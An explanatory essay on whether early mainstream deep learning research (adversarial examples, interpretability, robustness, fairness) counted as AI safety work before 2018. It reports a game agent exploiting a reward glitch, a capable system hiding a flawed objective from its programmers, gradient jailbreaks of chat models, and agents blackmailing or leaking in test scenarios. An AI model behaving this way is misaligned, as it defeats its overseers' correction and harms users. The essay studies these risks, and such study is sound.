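# Safety-relevant deep learning research outside the AI risk community before 2018

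## The two research groups and the gap between them

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program made of many layers of simple units learns a task from examples. After 2012 it became the standard approach to recognizing images. From 2013 onward, researchers at universities and technology companies published papers on what fools these systems, what happens inside them, how they behave on data unlike their training data, and whether they treat some groups of people worse than others. Few of those researchers gave catastrophic risk as a reason for the work. In the same years, a much smaller group worked on AI mainly because they feared that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe. Until about 2016, most of them worked on problems other than deep learning.

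The smaller group is the *AI risk community*, the researchers, institutes and funders whose main motivation before 2018 was that fear. *Mainstream machine learning* covers the university and company researchers who published at the usual conferences on machine learning, computer vision, language and security, whatever their private views on AI risk. *The lag* is the time between deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 and the start of safety research on deep learning systems. Its length depends on whether the early mainstream papers count as safety research, which is disputed.

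### Neural networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

A neural network is a long calculation. If the input is a photograph, the network receives a list of numbers giving the color of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, then outputs f(z) = max(0, z), which is z if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Without this last step, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, and so on up to the last layer, which produces one score for each possible label. A network with many layers is called "deep".

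Deep networks have many layers because raw pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may match closely. A classifier that works on raw pixels in one step cannot sort such pictures correctly. In a deep network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects. The network learns these detectors during training, without engineers designing them.

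Training adjusts the weights, which LeCun and colleagues compare to knobs; a typical system of the time could have hundreds of millions. The algorithm runs a few labeled images through the network and computes a single number, the error E, that measures how far the scores are from the right answers. For each weight it then works out the gradient, ∂E/∂w, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002. The gradient is 2, and the algorithm lowers the weight a little. The rule for every weight is

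w ← w − ε · ∂E/∂w,

where ε is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this with fresh batches of images until the error stops falling. Researchers call the procedure stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the examples.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the gradients for all of a network's weights in one backward pass. If x affects y and y affects z, then ∂z/∂x = ∂z/∂y · ∂y/∂x, so the algorithm can start from the error at the output and work back through the layers, reusing at each layer what it computed for the layer above. Finding the gradients by nudging millions of weights one at a time would take far too long.

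The backward pass can also continue down to the input. It then gives the rate at which the error, or the score for some label, would change if a *pixel* changed while the weights stayed fixed. Ordinary training doesn't need this rate, but much of the early research on how networks fail depends on it, because it indicates which pixels matter most to an answer and in which direction to change them to get a wrong one.

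All of these techniques existed well before 2012. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s, but by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks. An annual competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, changed their minds. Competing programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, first published in December 2012, describes that year's winning entry, a network built by a University of Toronto team and now called AlexNet. The network had eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters. It was "convolutional", meaning that it scanned every part of the image with the same small pattern detectors, which greatly reduced the number of weights. Training took five to six days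 on two graphics cards.

The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry scored 15.3%, and the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, scored 26.2%. The Toronto entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of them trained on extra images, but a single network without the extra data still had an error of only 18.2%.

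The margin mattered because most vision researchers then believed that a vision system needed careful design by people who understood the task. Around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a neural network paper by LeCun and collaborators on the ground that it gave no insight into how to design such a system. Within a year or two of AlexNet, the field had switched to deep networks, and by 2015 error rates had fallen by a further factor of three. The Toronto team had also found that larger networks and longer training kept improving the results, and expected more gains from faster chips and bigger datasets alone, so progress no longer depended on new ideas about vision. The choice of 2012 as the start of the lag is partly a convention, because speech recognition had switched to deep networks earlier, and Android phones were already using them to recognize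 speech that year.

### Who the two groups were

After AlexNet, mainstream machine learning was a large, well-funded field split between universities and companies, and researchers often worked at both. LeCun held posts at Facebook and New York University, and Hinton at Google and the University of Toronto. Researchers in the field broadly saw their problem as how to make machines see, listen, translate and predict accurately with as little hand engineering as possible.

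The AI risk community was tiny by comparison, and most of what follows concerns four organizations. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the wiki chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, it first aimed to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI and later shifted its emphasis to the dangers of building one. Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of a grant to MIRI dates the name change and the turn to full-time technical research to 2013, though *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) dates the name change to 2012. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015. Its main program, "Agent Foundations", was highly theoretical. Four of the five recent results that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy for review dealt with how a reasoner should assign probabilities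 to mathematical statements that it lacks the computing power to prove.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that its small staff at first worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because academic grants paid for it. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on threats to humanity's survival, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known case for worrying about AI. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, just as deep learning was taking off. The institute closed in April 2024.

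The other two came later and mostly supplied money and contacts. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organized a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI in 2015, and ran a research grant program funded mainly by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for that program and made AI risk one of its own priorities in 2016. Its grants soon enlarged the field, with $500,000 going to MIRI in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, in 2017.

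These organizations worried that a future system, far more capable than any yet built, might pursue a badly specified goal so effectively that people could no longer correct it or switch it off. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, explained the new priority in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and added that in his view the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day. Someone with that view has no obvious reason to start by studying why a 2013 image classifier mislabels a photograph.

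### The puzzle

The two groups had some contact from early on. Demis Hassabis spoke at an FHI conference in 2011, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the keynote at another in Oxford in 2013. Many well-regarded academics applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015. Still, Karnofsky saw "fairly little intersection" between people at the risk organizations and people with substantial experience in mainstream research. Some of the distance came from mutual wariness.

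The two groups' technical programs were further apart than their people were. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that half of its research team, three people, would spend at least the next year on safety problems for systems resembling current machine learning. Until then MIRI had taken no position in its agenda on whether advanced AI would resemble those systems. It attributed the change to deep learning's run of successes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) remarked in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of research problems from the same summer, that FHI and MIRI had so far "not focused much on applications to modern machine learning". Open Philanthropy's technical advisors were blunter, agreeing that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, within twenty years.

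By then mainstream researchers had been publishing on the failures of deep networks for about three years. Their work falls into four strands:

- Research on adversarial examples deals with inputs that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong, and with ways of training models to resist them.
- Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts of a network respond to and which features of an input produce a given answer.
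- Work on reliability measures how a model's accuracy, and the confidence it reports, hold up on inputs unlike those in its training data.
- Fairness research sets mathematical conditions on how a model's predictions or errors may differ between groups of people.

Anyone who looked in 2016 could have found work on all four topics. Amodei and colleagues devoted a section to unfamiliar data and described the machine-learning literature on accidents as large and diverse. They also listed fairness, security and transparency as related problems, citing six works each for fairness and security and four for transparency. Some, but not all, of those works concern deep networks.

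The lag was about four years if safety research on deep learning began with the risk community's own agendas, and closer to one if it began with the first mainstream papers on how deep networks fail. The four-year figure is a fair measure of how late the organizations were, but it probably overstates how late individuals were, since people read and argue about papers well before an institute builds a program around them.

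### People on the boundary

Some researchers belonged to both groups. Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and drew a diagram that LeCun and colleagues reprinted in their review. He also advised Open Philanthropy on AI risk, along with Dario Amodei of Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The funder had all four review MIRI's papers, and MIRI thanked them for ideas or discussion when it announced its machine-learning program. The four also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two colleagues.

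This report classifies papers by their stated aim and where they appeared, rather than by who wrote them. Sorting by person would give odd results, since anything Amodei or Olah published on neural networks in 2014 or 2015 could count as risk-community work because of jobs they took later. A paper is mainstream if it aims to improve, attack or explain a model and appeared at an ordinary machine-learning, vision, language or security conference. It belongs to the AI risk community if its stated aim is to address the dangers of advanced AI, or if a risk institute issued it as part of its program. Where the aim and the place of publication suggest different groups, the report goes by the aim.

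*Concrete Problems* is the hardest paper to assign to one of the two groups. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. It uses a cleaning robot as its running example and argues that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, but it also presents its research program as useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Because it appeared as a preprint, its place of publication is little help in classifying it. Its stated aim puts it with the risk community's 2016 agendas.

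The rule cannot account for a motive that an author left out. Karnofsky thought that academic machine learning gave people little incentive to engage with catastrophic risk, and a researcher who worried about it in 2014 may have had good reason to write only about image classifiers. Some papers classed as mainstream may therefore owe more to the risk community's concerns than their introductions suggest. Knowing which group produced a paper also doesn't settle whether it was safety research.

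## The case for counting the early work as safety research

The case for counting the early mainstream papers rests on a broad definition of safety research as any work that helps people understand and prevent harm from AI systems, whether or not it is motivated by fear of a future catastrophe. Someone who studies why steel cracks contributes to bridge safety even if she never thinks about a collapse. If the same holds for AI, safety research on deep learning was under way in ordinary university and company laboratories within about a year of the 2012 breakthrough, and the later date marks only when the AI risk community joined in. Whether the view succeeds depends on its *counting rule*, the test for what qualifies as safety research, because that test determines when the lag ends.

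### What a search of the literature found

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research to test the common belief that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. In November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete". To find work that the indexes missed, they also followed citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

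The indexes yielded 2,666 papers and snowballing another 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh screened the titles and abstracts, then read the full texts, and kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers too specific to one application to offer general lessons, and papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. They sorted the rest into eight types by the risk each paper addressed. The table lists the types from most to least common.

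| Risk type | Problems it covers |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Errors caused by wrong labels, odd cases or corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings people cannot inspect; breaches of privacy or ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, unsuitable models, slow retraining when needs change |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want |
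| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data that someone has manipulated |
| Non-stationary distributions | Data that change over time or differ from the training data |
| Undesirable behavior | Agents that resist correction, tamper with their rewards or rewrite themselves; superintelligence |

Three of the four strands of early mainstream work fit this scheme easily. Adversarial examples have their own row. Work on unfamiliar data belongs under noise and outliers or non-stationary distributions. Interpretability belongs under lack of monitoring, because both of the representative papers there are about explaining what a network responds to. The fourth strand, fairness, has no row, and a search for "safe", "robust" and "align" could easily miss papers on whether a model treats groups of people equally.

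Papers that discuss existential risk directly form the smallest category. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a shorter account for policy readers, Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing some risk. The number of papers per year has risen since 2016, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute partly to the spread of deep learning. That rise does little to date the start of safety research, because the dispute is about whether the few earlier papers count.

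Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the more important argument, that safety research has developed alongside each major technology and AI safety continues that engineering tradition. They mapped which terms appear together in the papers' titles and abstracts, found four clusters, and matched each to an established discipline. The cluster about trust, health and accountability has the same purpose as aviation and medical safety. Research on agents that learn under constraints resembles control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine within set limits. Work on classifiers that stay accurate in noisy conditions resembles reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks resembles computer security.

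One objection is that fixes for today's systems will not scale to a superintelligent one. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that simple early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This reply works well for failures that people can survive and study, but it is weaker against the AI risk community's main fear, a system that nobody could correct or switch off after the first serious failure.

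The results also depend on where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked. They left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the AI risk community's work appears in those places, so the review very probably undercounts it. They acknowledge that a single search soon goes out of date and that the keywords they added to each paper may reflect their own biases. Their follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organizations, including MIRI and FHI. It kept the same exclusion rules and still left out blog posts. In the enlarged collection of 1,780 papers, safety research looked mainly anticipatory, aiming to head off risks from AI capabilities.

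The 2025 picture of safety research as mostly ordinary engineering therefore describes the peer-reviewed literature better than the whole field. This weakens the case for counting the early papers as safety research only slightly, because they can belong to the field without being typical of it.

### A definition built on harm

A literature search can't settle what should count as safety research, because someone has to choose the search terms first. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue on philosophical grounds for what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project counts as AI safety if and only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI systems. These harms include biased decisions, leaks of private data, terrorist attacks and the loss of human control.

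Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many safety researchers to agree with this definition, but they argue that the field often works by a different one. They distinguish a group's *manifest* concept, which its members think they are applying, from its *operative* concept, which governs how they actually sort cases. *Concrete Problems* illustrates the manifest concept, since it described its subject as unintended and harmful behavior from poorly designed systems and did not require the harm to be catastrophic. In practice, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, researchers and organizations often treat AI safety as the study of catastrophic risks from future systems, and push work on bias, misinformation and privacy to the margins. Wikipedia's article on AI safety reflects both concepts, defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences and then adding that existential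 risk is its particular concern.

They think the mismatch matters because a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, what funders support and which experts governments consult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make the related point that when two communities share conferences but do not engage with each other, one may rediscover the other's ideas without citing them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge a definition by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it helps reduce harm. They argue that a definition based on catastrophe does badly on both. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and questions about how a model behaves under attack, or what its parts compute, have no deep connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained such material. A definition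 that put the two problems in different fields would hide their common cause.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm concerns gatekeeping. If only catastrophic risk from future systems counts, an experiment on a present system qualifies only on the assumption that its lessons will carry over. In practice, the researchers who state that assumption are the ones who already accept the catastrophic framing. Two papers could therefore report similar experiments, and only the one with the right framing would count as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risk by saying that work on it would lose its automatic priority but keep whatever priority it deserved on its merits.

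They are warier than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh of treating AI safety as a branch of engineering. A field defined by engineering methods would exclude most proposals for regulation, as well as philosophical work on whether advanced agents would have reasons to seek power. That disagreement doesn't affect the case for counting the early papers, because both sides accept that technical work on how networks fail can be safety research.

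The argument about boundaries became public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who were working on harms that AI was already causing and thought the letter focused too much on speculative ones. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, the exchange drew wider attention to tensions between two overlapping communities, "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety". The linguist Emily Bender objected to describing this as a split in her essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite her essay as an example of researchers questioning whether the "AI safety" community makes a unique contribution.

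The years before 2018 partly support Bender's title. A schism divides a single community, but mainstream machine learning and the AI risk community had separate origins. If mainstream researchers were already studying how deep networks fail, it is odd to date the start of the subject from when a second group took an interest.

Neither side can claim the older meaning of "safety" for itself, though. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the usual definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They trace how discussion of AI has stretched the word to cover both systemic injustice and human extinction, and see benefits and costs in the change. In the older sense, a system is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting and for a particular use. The networks in the earliest papers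 on adversarial examples sorted photographs and handwritten digits for research, and nobody depended on the answers. The engineering tradition is therefore less certain support for counting those papers as safety research than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's comparisons suggest.

### Testing a 2013 paper against the definitions

Both the Safety Conception and the review's exclusion rules refer to researchers' aims, and some early papers do poorly by that standard. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example", but its stated purpose was to report two counter-intuitive properties of deep networks. It described no potential harm and no attacker who might exploit the weakness. The practical benefit it proposed was that training on such examples might help networks do better on new data.

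On a plain reading, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) fails the Safety Conception, because its aim was to describe something surprising. It also fails the review's rule on motivation, since Szegedy and colleagues never mention a need for safe AI. A defender could answer that the Safety Conception applies to research *projects*, which can be larger than single papers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call understanding how systems behave a prerequisite for preventing harm, and they list adversarial robustness among the field's central questions. Perhaps the 2013 paper belongs because it opened a line of research that later aimed to prevent harm. But in that case the research became safety research only when it acquired that aim, and the lag ends some time after 2013.

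It is unclear whether the paper is among the review's 383 papers. The database search probably missed it, because neither its title nor its abstract contains a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", but snowballing could still have picked it up. The review's reference list omits it, but the list has only 179 entries, so it must also omit most of the 383 papers.

The references do include the best-known follow-up, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list as a representative contribution on adversarial attacks. But its stated aims were to explain why adversarial examples exist and to use them in training to reduce errors on ordinary test images. Its title and abstract also lack the search's safety words, so it was probably added through snowballing. Goodfellow and colleagues did call the weakness a flaw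 and saw an opportunity to fix it, and they warned that models that are easy to train are also easily misled. A generous reader could take that as a concern for safe AI, but a reader that generous would come close to including the 2013 paper as well.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh thus seem to have applied a looser rule than the one they wrote down. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the same kind of gap between stated and applied rules across the field. By contrast, the review has no category for fairness, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that research on algorithmic bias clearly belongs to AI safety because it aims to reduce harm.

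### Counting by aim or by effect

Rules based on a paper's aim can be much stricter than the Safety Conception. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel collected research on the safety of transformative AI, mainly from 2016 to 2020, to inform donors and to help researchers concerned with the subject find each other's work. They excluded any paper that would probably have existed without worries about transformative AI. Otherwise, they explained, they would have had to include every paper on topics such as adversarial examples, which they attributed to an interest in capabilities and near-term safety.

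Riedel and Deibel's rule has an advantage over one based on stated aims because a paper could qualify without mentioning transformative AI. Work by a researcher who kept quiet about catastrophic risk for the sake of appearances could therefore still count. Riedel and Deibel admit that the rule requires someone to guess at motives.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) sorts papers by subject, which avoids most of the guessing. It defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Its list of typical topics includes adversarial examples, explainability, unfamiliar data and bias, so the four strands of early work mostly qualify. Analysts labeled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier to label the rest. This is practical for counting thousands of papers, but it relies on a list drawn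 up after the topics had become familiar, and a list made before Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples could not have included them.

A rule based on effect would count a paper as safety research if it helped to reduce harm, whatever its authors intended. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research by its aim, but they would set priorities by a project's expected contribution to reducing harm. Their complaint about framing can also be made against their own definition. Suppose one team probes a classifier's weak points out of curiosity and another runs the same tests to prevent accidents. Under the Safety Conception, only the second team's paper counts, although readers learn the same facts from both.

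Classifying papers by their actual effects is awkward, however, because nobody can observe those effects when a paper appears. A paper that no one could have called safety research in 2014 might become safety research in 2020. The rule is also far too broad. Backpropagation and the 2012 ImageNet network made all the later safety experiments on deep networks possible, and if they count as safety research, there is no lag left to measure. ETO's definition avoids this problem by excluding general improvements in accuracy and efficiency, even when they bear indirectly on safety.

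A more workable standard is the effect a competent reader could have expected at the time. The 2013 paper does well by this standard. About a year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples seemed to expose "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms", and that correct answers on test data do not show that a model understands its task. Anyone planning to rely on a network for something important had reason to care about that, whether or not they had a view on superintelligence. Goodfellow and his coauthor Szegedy had also worked on the 2013 paper, so their reaction is better evidence of what specialists saw than of what the wider field saw.

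Whether to judge a paper by its aim or its expected effect depends on what the lag is meant to measure. Aim is the right test for when people set out to make deep networks safe, and by that test a paper written from curiosity does not end the lag. If the lag instead measures when knowledge useful for that purpose became available, expected effect is the better test, and there is a strong case for counting the 2013 paper.

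## The case against counting it

Judging the early papers by their expected effect requires deciding what they were supposed to be useful for. A skeptic can agree that the 2013 paper on adversarial examples taught engineers something useful but deny that it had much to do with the danger that worried the AI risk community.

### Mistakes and wrong goals

The AI risk community feared systems that would be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a network that mislabels a photograph isn't good enough at its task.

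MIRI's 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, contains an example of each failure. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell an old story about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well, and researchers then noticed that the pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on sunny days and those of American tanks on cloudy days, so it had only learned to measure brightness. Taylor and colleagues call this a parable, but they add a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich remembered from his own laboratory, where a classifier sorted insects by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day each slide was made.

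Their example of a wrong goal is a program that learns to play a video game with its score as the reward. If it finds a glitch that produces enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about. This happens because the programmers rewarded the wrong thing, not because the program lacks skill.

Greater capability affects the two cases differently. More varied photographs and a better learner would probably fix the tank network, whereas a better game player finds more glitches. A system that also understands its programmers has a reason to hide a flaw in its objective, because they would correct the flaw if they found it, making the system less likely to achieve its current objective. On this view, progress would reduce the problems mainstream researchers were studying but worsen the one that worried the risk community.

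The best reply is that an advanced system's goal may itself be a neural network. People can't write down most of what they want, so developers may train one network to score possible actions and build an agent that chooses the action with the highest score. The agent's search will find good actions, but it will also find actions that the network scores far too highly, and a more powerful search will find more of these errors. Someone attacking an image classifier runs the same kind of search when they look for the change in pixels that most raises the score of a wrong label. If the scoring network is as fragile as the classifiers of 2013, the agent will pursue bad actions that the network mistakenly scores highly.

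In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list a version of this argument among intuitive arguments they distrust. The same list contains the opposite intuition, that a superintelligent system would not fall for trivial changes to an image. The reply also doesn't apply to the video game, where the score was exact and no network had to estimate it. It makes adversarial examples relevant only to some wrong goals, depending on how developers specify those goals.

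Some failures don't fit neatly on either side. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) use the term "competent errors" for cases where an agent skillfully carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. They treat this as a robustness problem, alongside adversarial examples and rare events. The tank network was also competent in a sense, since it measured brightness very well.

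More recent work has tried to measure how capable models go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. If a model picks the same wrong answer every time, all of its error is bias. Hägele and colleagues found that on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, variance made up a larger share of models' error the longer they reasoned or acted. In one family of models, larger versions were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

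That would make the mainstream concern with unreliable systems look farsighted, but the result supports the reply less than it seems to. The tank network made the same mistake every time, so its error would count as bias, as would the errors of a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal. The split therefore doesn't separate incompetence from bad aims. It also measures each part's share of the error, not the harm done, and one consistent failure could matter more than a thousand random ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

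### Fixes that must survive greater capability

In the introduction to their agenda, Taylor and colleagues say that a solution has to work on systems much more capable than those of 2016. They reject, as a long-term answer, any solution that depends on a system's ignorance of a fact it could discover, or on its failure to think of a particular strategy. A test that exposes a bad objective only because the system hasn't realized it is being tested would not qualify. They also cite Paul Christiano's point that if safety methods don't scale with intelligence, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

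Taylor and colleagues also wanted guarantees that they admitted would seem extreme in ordinary applications, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Much respectable statistical work does not meet that standard. Conformal prediction, an established method, gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which they considered insufficient where a single error could be serious. Such methods also assume that future data will resemble past data. In the tank story, the Soviets might learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks as American ones, and the statistical guarantee would no longer hold.

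The early defenses against adversarial examples look weak by this standard. A defense that stops only the attacks known in 2014 fails once someone devises a better attack. As late as 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that defenses were struggling to keep pace with attacks. Much of the research also allowed the attacker to make only very small changes to the input, a limit that real attackers need not respect.

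But Taylor and colleagues' requirement applies to solutions, and much of the early work reported problems. A paper that describes a flaw stays useful as long as the flaw exists. Ren and colleagues point out that a standard attack on image classifiers, which uses gradients to find a harmful change to the pixels, has a direct counterpart for chat models, which uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model produce harmful content. The weakness and the general method of finding it therefore persisted as models became much more capable and moved from pictures to language, so the early work on attacks has a stronger claim to be counted than the early work on defenses.

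Taylor and colleagues also treated mainstream research as relevant. They wanted systems that notice when their training examples leave a question open and then ask a person, and they said the underlying technical challenge was the same as in the section of *Concrete Problems* on unfamiliar data. They expected that applying existing research on adversarial learning would take "a fair bit of effort". They devoted more of their agenda to new directions than to extending existing programs, but that was a judgment about where a small institute should work, and the existing programs could still have value.

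Hendrycks and colleagues add a reason to begin with weak systems. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. Solutions also need years of scrutiny. For example, a published proof of the four color theorem stood for years before anyone found the flaw. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that a particular early method will scale. Researchers have to test that by trying the method on later models.

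### Work that would have happened anyway

A company that sells driverless cars needs vision software that works in snow. If it will pay for that research anyway, an extra paper on the subject adds little to safety. Riedel and Deibel excluded most work on adversarial examples from their bibliography for a similar reason. A stronger version of the argument is that no special research is necessary, because a property such as robustness improves by itself as models become more capable.

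Ren and colleagues tested the stronger version. They combined the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, c = Bv. Each row of B holds one model's standardized test scores, and v is the set of weights that spreads the models out the most. This score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −100% that one reverses the other. For image models, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

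Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college admission tests correlate at 81.5%. The table gives their results for three strands of the early work, with every measure scored so that higher is safer.

| Strand | Benchmark or measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Natural photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
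| Robustness | Small deliberate changes to pixels | −41.8% |
| Robustness | Altered text (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Robustness | Three ways of tricking chat models into harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% (language), 98.5% (images) |
| Calibration | Root mean squared calibration error | 20.1% (language), 15.2% (images) |
| Bias | Questions whose answer the text leaves open (BBQ Ambiguous) | −37.3% |
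| Bias | Stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs); decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 28.5%; 33.2% |
| Bias | Questions whose answer the text supplies (BBQ Disambiguated) | 76.8% |

The two calibration results differ because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. If c is a model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of (p − c)² + p(1 − p), and lower is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. One that is 90% confident and right 95% of the time is slightly miscalibrated but scores 0.05. So more accurate models get better Brier scores even if they are no better calibrated.

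About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined correlated closely with general capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present capability gains as progress on safety. Their results support the case against counting early work on naturally difficult images, but not early work on deliberate attacks, where more capable models did no better and often did worse. They did not test interpretability or the detection of unfamiliar inputs because these lacked established benchmarks. They also suspect that tests like ImageNet-A measured something distinct from capability in earlier models, so a high correlation in 2024 doesn't show that similar work was redundant in 2014.

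Later studies have made it harder to infer a model's safety from any one benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only measure of bias that companies report for a new model, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. By contrast, refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones were clearly separate properties. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks, run on 134 models, measured three distinct abilities.

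Tests on agents, models that act through software tools, give little support to the idea that models become safer as they become more capable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behavior. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). With 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, so the evidence that more knowledge makes models behave worse in these scenarios is weak, but there is no sign that it makes them behave better.

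None of these correlations can show what research companies would have paid for. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda, addressed that question more directly in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He rated ten research areas by how much further work in each would help to prevent outcomes as bad as human extinction. He gave interpretability 8 out of 10, fairness 6, agent foundations (the kind of theory in which MIRI specialized) 3, and robustness to unfamiliar data only 1. He did not rate adversarial examples as a separate area.

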